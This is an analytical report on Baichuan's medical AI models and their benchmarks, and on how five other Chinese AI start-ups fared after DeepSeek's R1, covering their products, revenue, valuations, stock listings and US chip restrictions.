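Baichuan built SCAN-bench, with help from more than 150 doctors, to test how well a model conducts a consultation. HealthBench cannot test this because it grades single replies. The version of SCAN-bench used for M3 has 303 cases, each with a checklist of about 29 facts the model should get from a simulated patient. The model then chooses tests and makes a diagnosis.

M3 scored 74.9 for its questions, 12.4 points ahead of GPT-5.2-High and over 20 points ahead of hospital doctors with at least five years' experience. This does not show that M3 takes a better history than a doctor, because almost half of the checklist items are supplementary and an experienced doctor skips questions that would not change the decision. M3 also ranked first for diagnosis, at 74.4, which is a more meaningful result. But Baichuan designed both the test and the training, and the two reward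 much the same behaviour. M4 scored 79.0 on first visits and 74.7 on follow-ups.

M4's largest improvement is in remembering long medical histories, where it scored 86.9, against 65.8 for M3 and 81.7 for GPT-5.5. In another Baichuan test, which measures whether cited evidence is relevant, M4 scored 90.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 54.7. M4 did less well on a public set of 4,893 skin cases. It named the exact disease in 31 percent of them, and in 39 percent the right answer was not among its first six guesses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on both measures, at 28 percent and 45 percent.

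### Hospitals and patients

The AI paediatricians that Baichuan developed with Beijing Children's Hospital reportedly agree with expert panels 95 percent of the time, and the plan is to extend them to county hospitals in Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing. Baichuan is also building a cancer system with the National Cancer Center. In July 2026, 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026) reported that both systems were being validated in real clinics.

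An agreement rate of 95 percent is encouraging, but its meaning depends on the cases tested. If 90 of 100 children have ordinary infections, a system that recognises only those will agree with the experts 90 times. A rate of 95 percent would be very good on cases hard enough to need a panel, but the remaining 5 percent could still include the most dangerous illnesses, and the experts are sometimes wrong.

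Agreement also does not directly show whether children recover sooner or whether doctors miss fewer serious illnesses. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors use the system with similar patients whose doctors do not, ideally assigning them at random. County hospitals would be the best place to do this because they have fewer specialists, so a system that is merely as good as a Beijing panel could help a great deal. But it would also have to work with whatever history and test results a county doctor can provide.

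Baichuan also serves patients directly. In May 2026 it launched Baixiaoyi, an "AI family doctor" separate from Baixiaoying, its general assistant of 2024. One of Baichuan's examples shows how home use is supposed to work. M4 asked a man with a sore foot ten rounds of questions, suspected gout and sent him to a rheumatology department with a written summary. The doctor asked further questions, examined him and confirmed gout. Because Baichuan chose this example, it doesn't show how often M4 is wrong.

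Home use is also hard to reconcile with Baichuan's own description of M4. In *Baichuan-M4*, "clinical-grade" means ready for use under a doctor's supervision in controlled settings. It does not mean that M4 can diagnose or prescribe on its own, or that a regulator has approved it as a medical device. The developers warn that M4 may miss urgent conditions and that nobody should delay seeking care because of it, a warning that matters most for a patient alone at night with no supervising doctor. The publicity that 杨 relays nevertheless describes M4 as able to provide continuous care independently.

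### Money and competitors

In January 2026 Wang said that Baichuan had about 3 billion yuan in cash and planned to list in 2027. The March 2025 estimate was slightly above 3 billion. If both figures are roughly right, Baichuan used very little of its cash in those ten months. Retraining a general model every quarter would have cost about 900 million yuan over the same period, so narrowing its focus has at least given the company more time.

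It is less clear who will pay for the models. Hospitals can download M2 or M3 for free, and M3's licence allows commercial use. Baichuan claims that M2 runs on a single graphics card, with hardware costing about $1,400 (Zhang, 2025). By giving these models away, Baichuan created the same problem for its medical business that DeepSeek had created for its finance business. Keeping M4 closed could solve this, but hospitals often want to keep patient data on their own machines, which Baichuan used as a selling point for M2 and which an API does not allow. M4 also has to be clearly better than the free M3. Its memory for long histories is probably its best selling point, since chronic patients return many times.

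Baichuan competes for consumers with companies that have far larger audiences. Ant Group has a health app, Afu, and its own medical model, which scored 39.6 on HealthBench Hard in Baichuan's tests, 4.8 points below M3. ByteDance's Doubao also answers medical questions. Few users will notice a few points on a benchmark, so Baichuan will have to win them over with the hospitals' reputation or better follow-up care. Home users could also help improve the models, because Baichuan trains on difficult cases and doctors' corrections after removing personal details.

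In July, Baichuan was reportedly testing a workplace platform called Nia Teams, which seems to fit M4 better than it fits the company's medical strategy. The software around M4 divides work among several agents, keeps long-term records and blocks unauthorised actions, all of which could also be useful in an office. Selling Nia Teams might bring in money before the hospitals do, but it would also repeat what Wang had called his biggest mistake.

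## How the other five companies responded, and where they stand

Baichuan and 01.AI gave up general models, while the other four tigers, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, kept building them. By late 2026 investors valued each of those four well above Baichuan's last public valuation, which was 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2024.

Several of the six companies narrowed their focus after R1, but in opposite directions. Baichuan and 01.AI each concentrated on a market and gave up frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. Moonshot dropped other business to concentrate on models, and StepFun did the same less completely.

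### The quiet first half of 2025

KrASIA's *China's "AI tigers" return to the ring*, a translated 36Kr article from that summer, reports that most of the six went quiet after V3 and R1, reorganised and lost staff. By early July, about 41 percent of their staff had marked themselves as open to new opportunities on the job site Maimai. That figure is hard to interpret without one for an ordinary year. Changing the setting takes little effort, and two of the six companies were shrinking anyway.

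At least four of the five companies were still releasing models. The Korea Times lists two open models from MiniMax in January, two from StepFun in February and an image model from Zhipu in March. Moonshot released a reasoning model, K1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1, but it received little attention.

That changed in the summer, when MiniMax released M1 in June, Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July, and StepFun's Step-3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 followed within three days of each other at the end of July. All four had open weights. Before R1, according to Data Yuan's *大模型“六小虎”，现在都活得咋样？* (2026), the tigers that published weights did so only for small and medium models and offered their best ones only through a paid API. By mid-2025, none of the start-ups still competing had a closed flagship. Of all the changes in this period, the shift to open weights is the easiest to credit to DeepSeek. MiniMax's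 founder, Yan Junjie, said that if he could start again he would choose open source "from day one".

### 01.AI

01.AI turned away from very large models before DeepSeek released V3. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, later said the company had decided this internally in May 2024, the month of the price war, but that October he was still publicly promising never to abandon pre-training. In January 2025 most of the pre-training and infrastructure engineers moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud, and for a while a third of the desks in 01.AI's office were empty. Lee still believed bigger models would be better, but he thought large companies should pay for them, because one trillion-parameter training run cost tens of millions of dollars.

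01.AI kept its enterprise business and rebuilt it on other companies' models. Data Yuan calls the company the first to embrace DeepSeek fully. 01.AI now sells systems in which several AI agents work together, and it won a project to build Kazakhstan's national language model. Lee visits customers himself. In a letter for the company's third anniversary, he asked people to stop calling it a tiger and call it a leopard, whose Chinese name contains the word for money.

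TMTPost's *无人再议AI六小龙* (2026) reports that the company had audited revenue of 250 million yuan in 2025 and annual running costs of a little over 200 million. Lee's target for making a profit is nevertheless 2027, so the running costs may leave out part of the expense of delivering contracts. TMTPost puts contracted orders at 500 million yuan, while Data Yuan says orders had passed 1.5 billion by May 2026, though the two may be counting different things. Lee also plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in 2027.

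### Moonshot

Moonshot had the worst 2025 of the four that stayed, at least until July. Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reports that Kimi's monthly users fell from 36 million in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025. The company also went 16 months without raising money.

Moonshot responded by cutting products and advertising and putting its whole staff to work on K2. It therefore chose to accept the loss of some users, and others probably went to ByteDance's Doubao, which had 172 million monthly users by December 2025. It is impossible to say how many left because of R1. KrASIA reports that K2 had been in development since late 2024, so DeepSeek was not the only reason Moonshot returned to model research.

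K2 has a trillion parameters. Its successor K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and went to the top of an international coding leaderboard, ahead of every closed model. Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March to $300 million in June and above $1 billion by August, when over 70 percent came from the API. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives the June figure. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers and reserved its computing power for existing ones.

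This is surprising for a model that anyone can download, and size is probably part of the explanation. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, four times as much as V3, so few customers can run it themselves. Large cloud companies can, and Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a 30 percent share, according to a Tencent headline that accompanies 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*.

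Moonshot's models are also very good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

LatePost reported in September that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Osawa explains in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that the company first had to unwind its overseas holding company because of new Chinese rules.

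### Zhipu

Zhipu shut down less of its business than Moonshot did. It kept its contracts with government bodies, banks and energy companies, and released the weights of its best models. In April 2025 it became the first of the six to begin preparing for a stock market listing.

Zhipu mainly changed what it sold. Its GLM-4.5 was a mixture-of-experts model built for programming and for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Training took nearly three months. Zhipu learned K2's technical details only on the day Moonshot released it, and sped up the last month of training after seeing how good K2 was. The GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, attracted more than 150,000 paying users in two months.

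In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier. The API and its related platform brought in 86.5 percent of that, up from 15 percent. Data Yuan also reports that gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) rose from just below zero to 24.6 percent. That is probably the margin on the API business alone, since Zhipu's overall margin in 2025 was 41 percent. Zhipu now depends mainly on the API business because that business grew, not because Zhipu closed others.

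### MiniMax

MiniMax changed how it released models more than what it sold. It kept Talkie, Xingye and Hailuo, which have helped it reach 300 million users in total. It earns over 60 percent of its revenue outside China, which must have made competition from Doubao less damaging.

On 3 December 2026 MiniMax released M4, which is unrelated to Baichuan's medical model of the same name. According to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token, and MiniMax plans to release its weights openly. MiniMax used a fifth as much computing power on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards, as on pre-training. DeepSeek's equivalent figure for V3 and R1 together was about 5 percent, measured in GPU hours.

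In China, M4 costs 5 yuan per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens. The output price is ten times what DeepSeek charged in the price war of May 2024. Customers will evidently pay more for a model that can finish a programming job, even when its weights are free.

### StepFun

StepFun stopped using its own assistant to compete for consumers and instead supplied models to phone and car makers. By the end of 2025 it had released 29 models, most of them multimodal. Its software now runs on more than 42 million phones, and the carmaker Geely uses it in dashboards. In September 2026 StepFun's general model, Step 5 Preview, tied with Kimi K3 for second place among open models in Artificial Analysis's index, though it slipped to third in October.

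Sales have been slower. In mid-2025 StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, was aiming for 1 billion yuan of annual revenue, but revenue for 2025 was below 500 million. One of its investors says the company is still making large losses. In July 2026 StepFun presented its own phone, the STEPX Neo, but did not give a price, a release date or the main specifications. If it sells phones, it will compete with the phone makers that are its customers.

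### Revenue and valuations

The table uses figures from Data Yuan, TMTPost and LatePost. Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Annualised revenue, 2026 | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 724 million yuan (about $100 million) | $1.8 billion | HK$170 billion (about $22 billion), November |
| MiniMax | $79 million | About $800 million, August | HK$44 billion (about $5.6 billion), November |
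| Moonshot | Not published | Over $1 billion, August | About $50 billion, November |
| StepFun | Under 500 million yuan | About 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) | About $10 billion, after May's funding round |
| 01.AI | 250 million yuan | Not published | Not published |
| Baichuan | Not published | Not published | 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), July 2024 |

LatePost points out that ARR, the abbreviation used for these annualised figures, can mean either recurring subscription income or all recent income scaled up to a year, and that Zhipu and MiniMax have not said which they use. In August Zhipu reported an annualised figure of $1.6 billion for its API business. That implies $133 million a month, nearly as much as the whole company had earned in the previous six months. Such growth is possible after a successful model release, but one good month does not reliably predict income for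 a full year.

Even so, these companies have found paying customers on a larger scale than DeepSeek has. LatePost cites a report that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, half of what Zhipu earned in six months.

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. Their accounts for 2025, as given in Huxiu's *AI六小虎的分水岭* (2026), show how much it cost to stay in the race:

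- Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research, 4.4 times its revenue, and made an adjusted loss of 3.18 billion.
- MiniMax spent $253 million on research, 3.2 times its revenue, and made an adjusted loss of $251 million.

Their full net losses were larger, at 4.72 billion yuan for Zhipu and $1.87 billion for MiniMax. Most of the difference at MiniMax is probably an accounting charge, such as a revaluation of investors' preference shares, because its operations were too small to lose that much.

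Zhipu issued its shares at HK$116.20 and MiniMax at HK$165. On 6 August they closed at HK$1,087 and HK$297.20. Both then fell in the autumn sell-off. Zhipu's market value in November works out at roughly HK$380 a share, more than three times the issue price but about 87 percent below the peak. MiniMax had fallen 88 percent from its peak and was trading below its issue price. It has since recovered some of the loss. 马 (2026), in *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*, reports a rise of more than 19 percent on 3 December, the day M4 came out, and the shares rose another 17 percent on 4 December.

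Moonshot's valuation looks vulnerable. In November the stock market valued Zhipu at about 12 times its annualised revenue and MiniMax at about 7 times, while Moonshot's private investors are paying about 50 times. At Zhipu's multiple, Moonshot would be worth $12 billion, or $24 billion if it reaches its year-end target of $2 billion in annualised revenue. Moonshot may deserve a higher multiple than Zhipu because it has the better model, but public investors may not be willing to pay four times as much.

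### Did Baichuan leave too early?

In 2024 many people in the industry expected models to become interchangeable infrastructure and applications to make the money. According to TMTPost's profile of Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan's founder, they were half right. AI did have to find practical uses, but the strength of the model still determined which uses worked, and the first large market turned out to be programming, not medicine.

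Ru Liyun, who had wanted Baichuan to concentrate on coding, expected this. In early 2025 he was publicly optimistic about Anthropic, the American company that went on to do best in that market. Wang has since credited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with understanding the technology deeply.

Coding also suited a model company in ways that medicine did not. DeepSeek's published method for training R1 works on code almost directly, without simulated patients or doctors' grading criteria. Programmers in any country can subscribe on their own and can tell within minutes whether the model is good, while a hospital takes much longer to decide.

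But Baichuan would not necessarily have won. Zhipu spent slightly more on research in 2025 than the roughly 3 billion yuan Baichuan had in the bank. Baichuan could have paid for one serious attempt, but would then have needed new investors. It would also have started late. Moonshot was already developing K2 in late 2024, and by then Baichuan's general pre-training had reportedly almost stopped. StepFun stayed in the race and built a strong model, but still earned little.

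The profile also predicts that hospitals will choose whoever has the strongest model, regardless of how much a start-up knows about medicine. Baichuan can partly address this by building on the strongest open model available, without paying to train it. M3 is already built on one of Alibaba's open models. But competitors can do the same, so Baichuan's medical training has to add a lot on its own.

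Wang told reporters in May 2026 that a listing would not have made him less anxious. TMTPost suspects he was consoling himself. The share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax since then somewhat support his claim about anxiety. The claim is weaker as a defence of the decision not to list earlier, because it concerns his peace of mind rather than his investors' returns, and because he plans to list Baichuan in 2027 anyway.

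Some of the regret is based on the former employee's doubtful claim that Baichuan far outsold Zhipu in 2024, and Zhipu's accounts make that claim even more doubtful. Zhipu's revenue grew 131.9 percent to 724 million yuan in 2025, so it was about 312 million in 2024. Baichuan would have needed well over 200 million yuan beyond its API revenue to be far ahead.

Data Yuan, citing the same former employee, makes a narrower claim that compares only API revenue, and this may well be true. In the first half of 2025, only 15 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from its API and platform. If the share was similar in 2024, Zhipu earned about 47 million yuan that way, less than half of Baichuan's figure. Baichuan may therefore have been ahead in 2024 in the business that brought Zhipu its success two years later. However, Baichuan's customers were mostly buying for finance, while Zhipu's growth came from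 coding.

### What could still go wrong for the four that stayed

They are still losing money. Zhipu lost about 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue. Gaining customers does not automatically fix this, since every answer uses computing power. Zhipu has cut its cost per token by 80 percent since the start of the year, but it has to keep paying for new models.

A rival's release can also quickly erase a company's lead. Zhipu's shares fell 28.5 percent on 17 July, the day Moonshot released K3. Ten days earlier, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) had described a different worry, that early investors would soon be free to sell, but Zhipu rose 13 percent on the day its lock-up ended. Prices can swing widely even on good news. On 4 December, MiniMax was up more than 40 percent before it closed 17 percent higher, according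 to 每日经济新闻's *香港恒生指数收跌1.17%，恒生科技指数跌1.38%，MiniMax涨超17%* (2026). A company that needs to sell new shares to pay for training cannot plan around such a volatile price.

The large technology companies are also still competing. ByteDance had 37.5 percent of the Chinese market for models sold through the cloud in the first half of 2025, and LatePost reported in August 2026 that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice the size of K3. New competitors are arriving from other industries. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares three of them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, apparently meaning the games company miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

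Chips may be the hardest problem to solve with money. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely. That would be a serious setback for a company three months behind the best closed models.

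MiniMax has adapted M4 to run on Chinese chips from Huawei and Alibaba, but it did not train M4 on them. The rule therefore threatens the next generation of models more than sales of the current one.
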